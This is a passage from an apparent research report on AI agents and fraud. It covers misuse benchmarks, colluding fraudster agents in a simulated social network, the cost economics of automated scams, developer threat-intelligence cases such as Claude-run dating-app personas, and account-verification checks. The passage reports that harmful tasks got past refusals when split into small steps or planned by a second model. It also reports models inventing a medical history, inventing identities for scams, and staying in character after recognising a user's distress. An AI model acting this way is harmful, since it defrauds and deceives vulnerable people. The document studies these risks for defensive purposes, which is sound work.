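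Some agent systems use one model to plan and another to operate the screen, and this division makes harmful results more likely. On the 19 fraud and forgery tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of harmful results rose from 42.1% on its own to 89.5% when it followed instructions from a GPT-5 planner. Ding and colleagues then took 43 tasks of all kinds that Sonnet had earlier refused and replaced each instruction with the planner's complete list of subtasks. The rate rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. Sonnet could see the whole list, but it described clicks and keystrokes without their purpose.

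### Fraudsters who work together

All of these tests involve an agent working for one user. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, instead simulated a small social network in which language models played 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters. The fraudsters' system prompt instructed them to get as many users as possible to transfer money, and they could post, comment and send private messages. The 28 scenarios included fake investments, fake job offers, charity scams and romance scams.

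When DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters, 41 of the 100 users lost money if the fraudsters could share information privately, and 17 did if they could not. The models almost never refused. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but among the other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, and it did so only 0.3% of the time. The prompt stated the aim outright, so concealment can't explain the lack of refusals. Ren and colleagues blame safety training that concentrates on isolated questions and answers. Some models may also have treated the obviously artificial social network as a game.

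The 41% figure is very weak evidence about real people, because it depends heavily on which model plays the victims. With DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster, 11 of 100 simulated users lost money when a mid-sized Qwen model played them, four did when a larger Qwen model played them, and one did when DeepSeek-V3 played them. Unlike simulated users, real people have savings to lose and relatives to call, and they can be lonely or frightened. The comparison between fraudsters who coordinate and fraudsters who don't is more useful, because both groups faced the same victims.

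### What happened to the money

None of these studies defrauded a real victim, so their completion rates don't measure how often the frauds would succeed in practice. In the phone tests, a scam counted as complete when the message was ready to send. Nobody could ignore, question or report it, and the app had no chance to suspend the account afterwards. The replica shop used by Tur and colleagues has no fraud department, and their tasks all state the harmful purpose openly, which makes refusal easier than it would be in practice. Ding and colleagues worked inside a virtual machine, partly on copies of real sites. Ma and colleagues simulated the output of every tool. Ren and colleagues left out banks and anything that happens away from the social network.

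The prescription case came closest to testing an agent against a real check, and the check failed. But it involved only one doctor on one occasion. No study here tested an agent against a lender that compares stated income with a bank record, or against a bank that delays a suspicious transfer, so the completion rates overstate the danger in that respect. They also understate it, because a determined fraudster can try again and can use tricks that the phone study deliberately left out.

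### Newer models

Newer models have been released since these tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra handles harmful requests to agents, such as fraud, more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's tests used difficult examples representative of real use and graded the model's actions as well as its final reply. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing more often.

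Anthropic reports less change, with Mythos 5.1 refusing malicious computer-use requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models. In June, Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on computer-use safety. Opus 4.8 is the model that invented the medical history, so a score close to its own is not especially reassuring.

These are developers' tests of their own models, and they combine fraud with other harms. None repeats the phone tasks. I would guess that Astra would refuse more of those tasks than GPT-5.4, which refused 76%, but scores on one set of tasks have been poor predictors of scores on another.

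### What refusal training achieves

Given the same 50 tasks on the phone, GPT-5.4 completed three and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43. Both are capable commercial models, so the gap is good evidence that training can make a difference, although they differ in many ways and this was not a controlled experiment. Still, anyone could misuse most of Gemini's skill just by asking, which few could do with GPT-5.4's. A refusal also comes before anyone is harmed and doesn't depend on catching the fraudster. It probably works best on people like the loan applicant, who have a dishonest idea and an ordinary assistant and may not bother to look for another assistant.

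Agents that refuse harmful tasks sometimes refuse harmless ones too. In tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5 refused 8.3% of harmless tasks. Ding and colleagues tested a protective system that monitors an agent's screen and corrects its reasoning. It cut one agent's harmful results to 16%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. However, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 refused 74.4% of the harmful tasks in Ma and colleagues' tests and none of the 60 harmless ones.

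That version of Qwen3 has open weights, so open models can refuse. But a person who runs one on his own computer controls the system prompt, the output and the weights, so he decides whether it keeps refusing, and no developer can withdraw his access. He may not need to change anything, since three of the open models in the phone study never refused, and some of them run on a single consumer graphics card. Sun and colleagues say that their defences do not cover this case.

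This means refusal training cannot prevent fraud by agents, though it may still make some frauds harder. A fraudster whom the best commercial models refuse has to use another model, and how much this hinders him depends on the fraud. It makes almost no difference for sending scam messages. GUI-Owl, a small open model, completed 78% of the phone tasks, and DeepSeek-R1, which also has open weights, was the most successful model at fraud in the simulation by Ren and colleagues. A long application with follow-up questions from a lender takes more skill, so a weaker model might be much less useful to him there.

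The other difficulty is that an agent often cannot tell whether a task is fraudulent, and this would remain true even if every model had excellent safety training. Entering an income of £48,000 on a loan application is honest if the applicant earns that much, but the agent usually has no payslip to check the figure against. An agent that refused whenever it could not verify a figure would be useless to honest borrowers. Dividing a task into steps removes what little evidence the original request contained. Tur and colleagues took 49 harmful tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused and had a person give it the steps one at a time, and it carried out all 49.

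Models can recover some of the missing context. In one experiment by Ding and colleagues, a planning model refused 15 of 80 tasks when it had to describe each as a single piece of work, but only five when it handed them out in tiny steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier than previous models did, for instance by asking what something is for before making it. Such questions may expose careless fraudsters, though not those who have prepared an answer.

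### Looking at the account

Developers also look for misuse across multiple requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026) builds its tests from series of small subtasks that seem innocent individually but together reveal a harmful purpose, such as fraud or impersonation. A model can detect the pattern if all the subtasks are in one conversation, but only the company that runs the service can connect subtasks spread over several conversations.

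OpenAI describes several measures of this kind. Separate classifiers check the model's use in production. A system called safety context combines warning signs from different conversations. For users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk, the model can also refuse a broader range of requests. This last measure eases the conflict between safety and usefulness, because the company can be strict with suspicious accounts without being equally strict with everyone else. However, OpenAI's published tests of safety context concern self-harm and violence, so they do not show how well it works against fraud.

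In the simulated social network, Ren and colleagues had a language model read each account's public activity and remove suspicious accounts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster, the share of users who lost money fell from 15% to 3%. The monitoring model caught about three quarters of the fraudsters and removed no ordinary users. Warning labels reduced the share of victims only to 10%, and the fraudsters' success rate in private conversations rose slightly, from 45.8% to 50%. Results on a real network would very likely be worse, since real fraudsters adapt and real users sometimes behave oddly for innocent reasons.

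Like refusal training, account-level checks cover only people who use the developer's own service. They also depend on a pattern, and a man who inflates his income on a single loan application doesn't leave one. The developer of his agent sees a request to fill in a form with a plausible number. The lender is better placed to discover the lie, because it can ask him for a payslip.

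## Whether agents make fraud cheaper

A fraudster who has found a willing model still has to decide whether it is worth using. He could do the work himself or pay somebody to do it, as fraudsters always have. The argument that agents will change this decision, and so increase fraud, has five premises:

1. The cost of human labour limits how much fraud people commit.
2. Agents can do that labour.
3. Agents cost less than the workers they would replace.
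4. Criminals will adopt them for that reason.
5. Banks, platforms and the police will not absorb the increase.

The second and third premises are fairly secure for frauds that consist mostly of conversation. The first is true of only some frauds, and how much the rest of the argument matters depends on it.

### The break-even rate

The expected profit from one attempt at fraud is

$$pV - c$$

where p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, V is the amount the fraudster keeps if it does, and c is what he spends on the attempt whether or not it succeeds. He breaks even when pV equals c, so the lowest success rate at which the fraud pays is

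$$p^{*} = \frac{c}{V}$$

Suppose a scam takes $70 from each victim, and a worker paid $3 an hour spends ten minutes on each conversation. Each conversation costs 50 cents, so the scam breaks even if one person in 140 pays. If software holds the same conversation for 1.5 cents, the scam breaks even if about one person in 4,700 pays.

Using software instead of paid workers saves the fraudster less than 50 cents per attempt. The saving matters mainly because it lets him make money on a group of people even if only one in 1,000 would pay. He would lose money on the same group if he used paid workers. He therefore has a reason to contact far more people, most of whom will never send him anything.

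### Conversation for a few cents

Some kinds of fraud need a lot of labour. In romance-baiting, a scammer builds an online relationship with someone over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of the syndicates that run these scams, found that about 87% of their workers handle the early stages, which consist of repetitive, scripted text chats with targets. United Nations investigators estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

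*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether current models would do this work. Squire is a researcher at F-Secure, which sells protection against scams. In the scam tested, which is common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace, a seller offers an item for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each of ten models played both seller and buyer in 120 conversations, with buyers ranging from credulous to guarded. In 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), the buyer paid in advance, usually by the third turn.

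The seller's instructions contained no trick to get round the models' safeguards, but they also did not mention a scam. They told the model to obtain $70 for delivery, or half of it up front, and to discourage the buyer from collecting the furniture. A pushy but honest seller might give much the same instructions, so this is another covert task. Grok 4.7 still refused all 120 conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in its role but agreed to take payment on delivery, which would get a scammer no money. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, and some of them invented a name and phone number when a guarded buyer asked who they were dealing with.

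Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A scammer would pay for only one side. With four of the cheaper models, the cost per payment was under half a cent.

The 61% success rate is almost no evidence of how often people would pay, because Squire had instructed the buyers to want the furniture and to pay once their conditions were met. The cost of 1.5 cents per conversation is much better evidence about real fraud. Even if only one real buyer in 500 paid, the model would cost about $7.50 per payment, which is small beside a $70 fee. Real conversations would probably be longer and cost more, but at that payment rate the cost could rise about ninefold before it reached the fee.

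Cheap conversation may also change what scammers write. In 2012 the computer scientist Cormac Herley argued that so many scammers say they are from Nigeria because such a notorious and implausible story drives away sceptical people before they use up the scammer's time. A scammer who pays a cent or two per conversation has less need of this filter, so he can tell a more believable story and keep talking to people who will probably see through it.

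### Comparing an agent with a wage

Operating an app costs more than chatting, because the model has to process a new screenshot at every step. Sun and colleagues recorded these costs in their phone study. A person took 78 seconds per task on average, so a worker could do about 46 tasks an hour. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.215 per task, and the hourly wage at which a worker would cost the same is

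$$\frac{3600}{78} \times \$0.215 \approx \$9.92$$

For Seed 2.0 Pro, at $0.0375 per task, the wage is $1.73. These figures assume that the agent never fails. If we divide the cost by the share of tasks each agent completed on the phone, the equivalent wage rises:

| Model | Cost per task | Equivalent hourly wage, no failures | Equivalent hourly wage, counting failures and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
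| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.215 | $9.92 | $11.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.121 | $5.58 | $93 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | $0.0375 | $1.73 | $2.22 |

GPT-5.4 is cheap per attempt but very expensive per completed misuse task, because it refused most of the tasks. Each cost here is the study's cost per step multiplied by 30, the most steps an agent could take. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because runs can end sooner. The $93 for GPT-5.4 is an upper limit, since a refusal ends the run early.

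Sun and colleagues conclude that commercial models offer no cost advantage for large-scale misuse, but that depends on whom the models replace. A fraudster in London would pay more than $11.54 an hour for legal clerical work, while a compound that holds its workers by force probably spends less, even counting food, beds and guards. Gemini also took about 320 seconds per task, four times as long as a person, though a fraudster can run many copies at once.

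Small local models change the cost comparison more than any difference in wages does. Sun and colleagues treat the cost per task as negligible for GUI-Owl and AutoGLM-Phone, neither of which refused anything. If GUI-Owl's graphics card draws 450 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 58-second task uses about a tenth of a cent of electricity. The fraudster still has to buy the card and keep the system working, but no plausible wage would make human labor as cheap.

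These prices are from June 2026. Both the prices and the models have changed since then, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost.

### Identities, accounts and a way to be paid

All of this concerns labour, which may be a small part of c. To defraud a lender, a person needs an identity that passes the lender's checks, an account in that name, and a way to withdraw the money before anyone stops the payment. If these are scarce or expensive, cheaper labour hardly matters.

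Suppose, for illustration, that the identity, the account and the withdrawal together cost $20 per attempt, and that a worker paid $10 an hour spends 78 seconds on the form, which adds $0.22. Replacing the worker with an agent that costs nothing to run cuts the total from $20.22 to $20.00, a saving of about 1%. If a successful attempt brings in $500, the break-even success rate falls from 4.04% to 4.00%, which is too small a difference to change a fraudster's plans.

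The result depends heavily on how much work an attempt takes and how many attempts can share an account. The figures below are also invented, and only the contrast between them matters.

| Illustrative fraud | Labour per attempt | Other costs per attempt | Saving if labour were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false application, with its own identity and account | $0.22 | $20 | 1% |
| Short marketplace scam, with 100 conversations sharing a $20 account | $0.50 | $0.20 | 71% |
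| Romance scam with 40 hours of chat at $3 an hour | $120 | $20 | 86% |

So the objection is strong against false applications and much weaker against scams that work through conversation. In the second row, the saving depends on how long the account lasts. If the platform suspends it after two conversations instead of 100, the other costs rise to $10 per attempt and removing the labour cost saves less than 5%. An agent that sends messages faster than a person may also get the account suspended sooner.

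When the payoff V is large, the cost c of each attempt may not be what limits the fraudster. A false application for student aid can bring in thousands of dollars, so even $20 per application is trivial. The number of applications he can make is limited by how many usable identities he has.

Research on the economics of cybercrime mostly supports the objection. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) compare cybercriminals to small technology companies, which rarely invent anything and whose success depends on how well they are organised. They argue that a key barrier to growth for many of these businesses is automating the "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out, which the police and other defenders try to make harder. Competition between criminals for the same resources also limits growth.

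But some of these other costs are labour too. Scammers often move stolen money through mule accounts, whose holders may not know they are helping a scam. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), scammers recruit the account holders through fake job offers, romance scams and similar deceptions. A model that can persuade a buyer to pay a delivery fee can presumably also persuade a jobseeker to receive a payment. Mule accounts might therefore become cheaper as conversation becomes cheaper, at least until banks close them faster than scammers can recruit. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, which could matter more than the direct saving on labour.

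### What criminals say to each other

If agents made fraud much cheaper, criminals should be discussing them. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for such discussions. They found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed 3,203 of them closely.

They had described two possible futures in advance. In the first, the Stand-Alone Complex, an individual can buy a "crime gang in a box" that runs largely by itself. In the second, Vibercrime, chatbots help people write code and do routine tasks, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. The evidence was closer to Vibercrime, though in some ways chatbots helped even less than that scenario assumed. Beginners got little from coding assistants and mostly kept using other people's scripts. Sellers advertised "dark"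 models with no safeguards, but customers rarely reported success with them, and the apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was little more than an unrestricted chatbot.

Adoption was highest in activities that criminals had already mostly automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues also found that safeguards had an effect. By late 2024, forum users were complaining that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Many turned to open models, which they found slower and less useful.

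This is good evidence that AI had not transformed small-scale cybercrime by the end of 2025, but weaker evidence about agents in late 2026, which are far more capable. The study also focused on underground forums and left out serious organised crime groups, such as those behind the scam compounds. People who have found a profitable method may keep it secret, although Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers on these forums would have good reason to boast about one.

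### Advice, partial automation and autonomy

Reports from AI developers cover some of the organised groups that forum research misses. Readers of these reports need to distinguish three levels of AI use. At the advice level, a model writes, translates or explains something, and a person decides what to do with it. Under partial automation, software carries out some stages of a fraud and people handle the rest. Under autonomy, an agent would run the fraud from first contact to final payment. Headlines about "AI scams" cover all three levels, but only autonomy would remove human labour altogether.

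Most of the cases that OpenAI has published are at the level of advice. Its report *Scam operations* (October 2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of the activity consisted of "fitting AI into existing scam playbooks", typically by translating and writing messages and producing social media content. One group staged a group chat in which a fake investment expert talked to several fake investors while the target watched, and used OpenAI's models to translate the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. A scam centre in Myanmar also used the models to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts.

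OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a scam that targeted victims of other scams. Its operators posed as law firms that could recover the lost money for a fee. They used OpenAI's models to generate fake bar association membership cards, but they most often asked for translations.

The same report contains a clearer example of partial automation. A group very probably operating from Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman he was looking for and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, automated replies and human workers continued the conversation. A "mentor", a person using ChatGPT, then pressed the target to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions", ending with the "kill", the operators' term for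 the final and largest payment.

In this scheme, software first sorted through everyone who responded, and people took over when real money was at stake. We would expect this division of work from the break-even formula. A small drop in the success rate loses the fraudster little money at the start, when most people will leave anyway, but much more at the end, when a clumsy reply could lose a $12,000 payment. A fraudster may therefore keep human workers for the last stage long after software has become cheaper.

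By July 2026, people were still doing much of the talking to scam victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT to create personas, translate messages, forge documents and keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. The network had daily access to a capable model but was still recruiting people to chat, and it used ChatGPT to write advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and accommodation. Some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts, so the network may have been holding some workers against their will.

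Syndicates may still use human workers because the safeguards on commercial models have made full automation unreliable, because trafficked workers are so cheap that replacing them saves little, or because managers are slow to change. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that some syndicates already employ AI specialists and run pilot projects, and predicts that full automation will follow once syndicates see competitors profit from it. The published cases are equally consistent with that prediction and with a lasting division of labour between people and software.

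### The dating-app network

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the largest documented case of automated conversation. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. The studio advertised its service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages.

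A user in the United States swiped through a feed in which about three in four profiles were AI personas. The rest were real people, and the user had no way to tell which were which. Each match and message used up part of an allowance, which the user refilled with coins bought in the app. The personas had instructions never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and kept a record of the users who seemed to doubt that their matches were human.

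The studio hired the real people as gig workers to do what Claude could not, such as appearing on a live video call or following a user on social media. It paid them for each message, call and follow. To send a message, a worker tapped one of three replies suggested by a smaller model from another company. A third model produced images for the profiles.

At 30 seconds per message, people would have needed nearly 20,000 hours to write Claude's messages, which is about 250 people working full time for the two weeks. The case is strong evidence that models can replace labour in a large, real deception, and that at least one business found this worth doing. It is also the best evidence of what models could not replace, because the studio still needed human faces to make the service believable and still had to get its apps into the stores, collect payments and obtain access to Claude through resellers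 that supplied a rotating pool of accounts.

The personas had little autonomy. Each one wrote the next message in a conversation that the studio had designed, and the surrounding software handled matching, pricing and payment. Anthropic did not publish the studio's revenue, so we cannot work out p, V or the profit per user. The deception was also unusually easy to automate, because the studio earned money from the conversation itself and never had to persuade anyone to make a large transfer.

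Claude's safeguards did little to stop it. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed that paying users thought they were dealing with a person. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies.

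### Cheaper supplies for other fraudsters

Anthropic's earlier *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) is more directly relevant to the objection about identities and accounts. Several of its cases involve people who used Claude to supply other criminals.

One operator ran a Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers and advertised Claude as its "high EQ" (emotionally intelligent) model. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, who were its customers rather than the scams' victims, and some of them may only have tried it once. A person still had to choose each target and send each message, so the bot's help counts as advice, though it provided this in bulk and in several languages.

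Another used Claude's coding tool to maintain an invitation-only store that checked and resold stolen credit cards. A third had the model sort data stolen from people's computers into profiles of potential victims. A fourth used it to build parts of a service selling synthetic identities, which combine real and invented details to create people who don't exist. Anthropic gives very little detail about the last case.

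In the card store, the model helped to write the software, and ordinary programs then checked the cards. Once such a program works, it needs no agent and may cost almost nothing to run. It may also keep running after the account is banned, though the model can no longer improve it. If these suppliers passed their savings on, the $20 in the earlier illustration would fall, and a fraudster could benefit from AI without using it. The size of this effect is unknown because Anthropic doesn't report the prices of cards or identities before and after suppliers began using AI.

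North Korea places workers in remote technology jobs under false identities, and the FBI estimates that their salaries bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes. These workers used to need years of training, which limited how many the government could deploy. Anthropic reported that some of them used Claude to invent a career history, prepare for interviews and then do the job. It judged that they could not write basic code or professional English without Claude. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job.

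Anthropic inferred that the workers lacked skill because they asked simple questions, but competent programmers ask simple questions too. If the inference is right, the model removed a limit on how many people could commit this fraud, because training takes years and nobody can buy it quickly. That would save far more than a few cents per message. However, a person still attended the interview and held the job.

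In every fraud case in these reports, people chose the scheme, set up the accounts and arranged to collect the money, so none was autonomous.

### Why developers' reports are a selected sample

These cases show that certain things have happened. They cannot show how common they are, because of how they came to be published.

A developer sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI describes itself as "one AI company among many" in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). It reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that offenders increasingly use several models. The dating-app studio divided its work among at least three. No developer can see what a fraudster does with an open model on his own computer, and such a fraudster has the lowest costs and faces no refusals.

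The developer also has to notice the misuse. Careful offenders are harder to catch, and investigators find some cases only because another company tips them off, as WhatsApp did with the Cambodian network. The developer then decides what to publish. Anthropic states that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Selecting cases this way is likely to leave out routine uses such as translation, even if together they did more harm.

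Finally, estimates of losses often rest on the criminals' own claims. For the Indonesian dating scam, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed, which suggested that they worked on hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and scam workers may exaggerate to their managers.

Selecting for novelty makes criminals' use of AI look more sophisticated than it usually is, while some of the most automated operations probably go unseen because they run on local models. Hughes and colleagues add that security companies have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon". Outsiders can rarely correct for these distortions. Mai and colleagues (2026) note in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, that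 incident reports seldom specify which model was involved or how existing defences performed.

Mai and colleagues tested models directly and found that they gave limited useful information on fraud and cybercrime when users did not use advanced methods to get round their safeguards. That fits the pattern in OpenAI's cases. Scammers already know how to run a scam, so they have little use for a model's advice about fraud. They want it to produce fluent text in languages such as Indonesian at any hour.

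### Forecasts and losses

Firms that sell fraud protection tend to predict a steep rise in losses. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte, which advises banks on fraud, forecast that generative AI could raise fraud losses in the United States from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Steady growth between those figures would put losses at about $22 billion in 2025. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, the FBI's complaint centre recorded $20.9 billion in cyber-enabled losses that year, 26% more than in 2024.

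The forecast was roughly on course, but that does not show that AI was the cause. The FBI's total had already risen from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, when almost no scammer had a useful language model, and it was growing faster then than it is now. The total also combines frauds that AI could plausibly make cheaper with others that it barely affects, and it depends on how many victims report their losses.

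OpenAI has found that criminals mostly add AI to old methods. This is weak evidence against forecasts of rising fraud losses, though it is sometimes treated as a rebuttal. A scam compound that translates its messages instantly can use its old methods on people in ten more countries, so losses could rise a great deal without any new kind of fraud. The finding does count against the idea of autonomous agents replacing scammers altogether. OpenAI also has an interest in this conclusion, since it would prefer not to be responsible for a new kind of crime.

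Its February 2026 report also gives a reason to doubt that cheaper text leads directly to more victims. In the Indonesian scam, paid advertisements seem to have been key to engagement. These cost money, and platforms can refuse to run them. If reaching people is the main expense, c falls by much less than the price of conversation.

### Whether defences can keep up

People can also use language models to detect fraud cheaply. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. This is encouraging, but a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people, while someone who checks a suspicious message protects only themselves.

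When scam victims make the payment themselves, the password, device and location are all correct, so the bank doesn't see the usual warning signs. Victims also bear most of the cost. A US Senate investigation found that the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023. Banks that rarely have to repay victims have less reason to spend heavily on preventing these scams.

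Some defenders waste scammers' time by pretending to be victims, a practice called scambaiting. This tactic is weaker against a scammer who uses a language model, because an hour of conversation then costs perhaps a few cents instead of taking an hour of the scammer's work. Scambaiting can still be useful if it gets the scammer to name the account where the money should go, because a bank can then close that account.

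Defences that act on accounts and payments seem more likely to hold up in general, because they target the parts of fraud whose cost agents have reduced least. If a platform demands stronger proof of identity, or a bank delays a first payment to a stranger, c rises or p falls by the same amount whether a person or a model wrote the messages. In the earlier illustration, adding $1 to the price of a usable account would more than cancel the 22 cents a fraudster saves by replacing his worker.

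## Creating accounts and proving who is behind them

A fraudster who can talk to victims for a cent or two still needs accounts to do it from. The price of an account depends mostly on what the website requires at sign-up. Agents and image generators have weakened several of the usual checks, and engineers have proposed new ones that would give websites more information about who is behind an account or an agent.

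### What an account is for

An account ties a series of actions to someone the service can limit, charge or ban. The library in the first section can let its new member borrow ten books at a time, fine her for losing one and suspend her if she never brings any back. To do this, the library has to recognise her when she returns, and it has to be difficult for her to return as somebody else, but the library hardly needs her name.

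People use "fake account" for several different things, and not all of them are fraudulent.

| Type of account | Example | Is it fraudulent? |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous account | A nurse writes about her job on a forum under an invented name | No. The forum never asked for her legal name |
| Duplicate account | A man signs up to a film service again to get another free month | Usually only a breach of the terms. It can be fraud if he lies to get money or property, such as a cash bonus for new customers |
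| Synthetic identity | Someone combines a real social security number with an invented name and opens a credit card | Yes |
| Stolen account | A thief logs in with a shopper's password and spends her balance | Yes. He implies that he is the shopper |

FedPayments Improvement's *What Is Real?*, a page from the Federal Reserve's work on payment security, defines synthetic identity fraud as inventing a person or organisation from a mix of personal details in order to gain by some "dishonest act". A novelist who creates a social media page for a character does not meet this definition, because the purpose is not dishonest.

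Stricter checks at sign-up do not stop account theft, because the real owner of a stolen account passed the sign-up checks when opening it. Stricter checks may also make existing accounts more attractive to steal.

### From one benefit to n benefits

Suppose a service gives each new account a benefit worth B, and opening one more account costs a. Someone who controls n accounts collects n benefits, and his net gain is

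$$n(B - a)$$

If a service allows one benefit per account, a person who opens many accounts can collect the benefit many times. The limit works as intended only if an extra account costs at least as much as the benefit is worth, or if something other than cost keeps the number of accounts small. If a food delivery app gives each new customer $10 of credit and an extra account costs 50 cents, someone who opens 100 extra accounts gains $950 after paying for the accounts.

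*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) lists free trials, computing credits and early product tests among the offers that people exploit by opening multiple accounts. Extra accounts can also distort votes and reviews. If 520 people prefer one design and 480 prefer another, a person with 41 extra accounts can reverse the result. A restaurant with 20 honest reviews averaging three stars can reach four stars by adding 20 false five-star reviews. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules.

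Cheap accounts also weaken bans. A banned user loses the account's reputation and has to pay for a new account. If a new account costs a few cents and the banned one was only a day old, the user loses almost nothing.

None of this requires a language model, but agents reduce the labour part of *a*. They also make a large *n* more useful, because an agent can write a different review from each account and answer questions about it.

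### What another account costs

Many platforms check new users by texting a code to their phone, and some vendors will pass this check for a fee. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, December 2025) describes an index of these fees for more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. Prices also differ between platforms, from about $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

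A working account may cost more than the advertised price. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 26 cents per attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 with the first vendor and 29 cents with the second.

The earlier marketplace scam example assumed that an account cost $20. If the platform suspended it after two conversations, free labour cut the scammer's costs by less than 5%. If a replacement account costs 26 cents, it adds only 13 cents per conversation, and removing 50 cents of labour cuts the total by 79%. This probably overstates the scammer's saving, since some platforms ask for more than a phone number and buyers may distrust a new profile. But where a phone check is the only obstacle, suspending accounts quickly does much less to offset cheap labour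 than it would if accounts cost $20.

Differences between countries suggest that regulation can raise prices. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications. They still sold verifications for other countries, however, and a Facebook account registered in one country works in another. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply this market, but the year of price data ends too soon to show the law's effect.

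### Pools of fraudulent accounts

AI companies have the same problem with their own accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but in September 2026 it reported that several Chinese AI developers were using Claude through proxy services. These services had opened thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. The developers mostly wanted Claude's answers to train their own models.

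Anthropic attributes the largest of these campaigns to Alibaba, which it says used two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to the second, whose size Anthropic does not give. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used a separate network of 5,380 accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period. If it spread them evenly, each account sent about 56, no more than a single busy customer might send, so a limit on each account would barely have slowed it down.

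The report does not show that agents opened any of these accounts, and scripts or paid workers could have done it. Anthropic is also accusing its competitors, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it has blamed the right ones. But whoever was responsible, the case shows that a ban achieves little against someone with accounts in reserve. Banning nearly 5,000 accounts at once would ruin most small fraudsters, but here it seems to have caused only a brief interruption.

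Anthropic now tries to connect suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group. It can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or other abuse, and it bans those who fail. Most customers therefore avoid a document check, but Anthropic has to notice the abuse first. The studio behind the dating-app personas had sent millions of messages before it was banned.

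### What each check proves

A CAPTCHA tests whether a human is present. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, which they had to solve by clicking, dragging and typing on a page. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%. Four of the eight models copied distorted text without error, so this original kind of CAPTCHA no longer separates people from software. A year earlier, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) had found the best agents far below human level on 20 kinds of puzzle. The two tests differ too much to measure the rate of improvement, but it was clearly fast.

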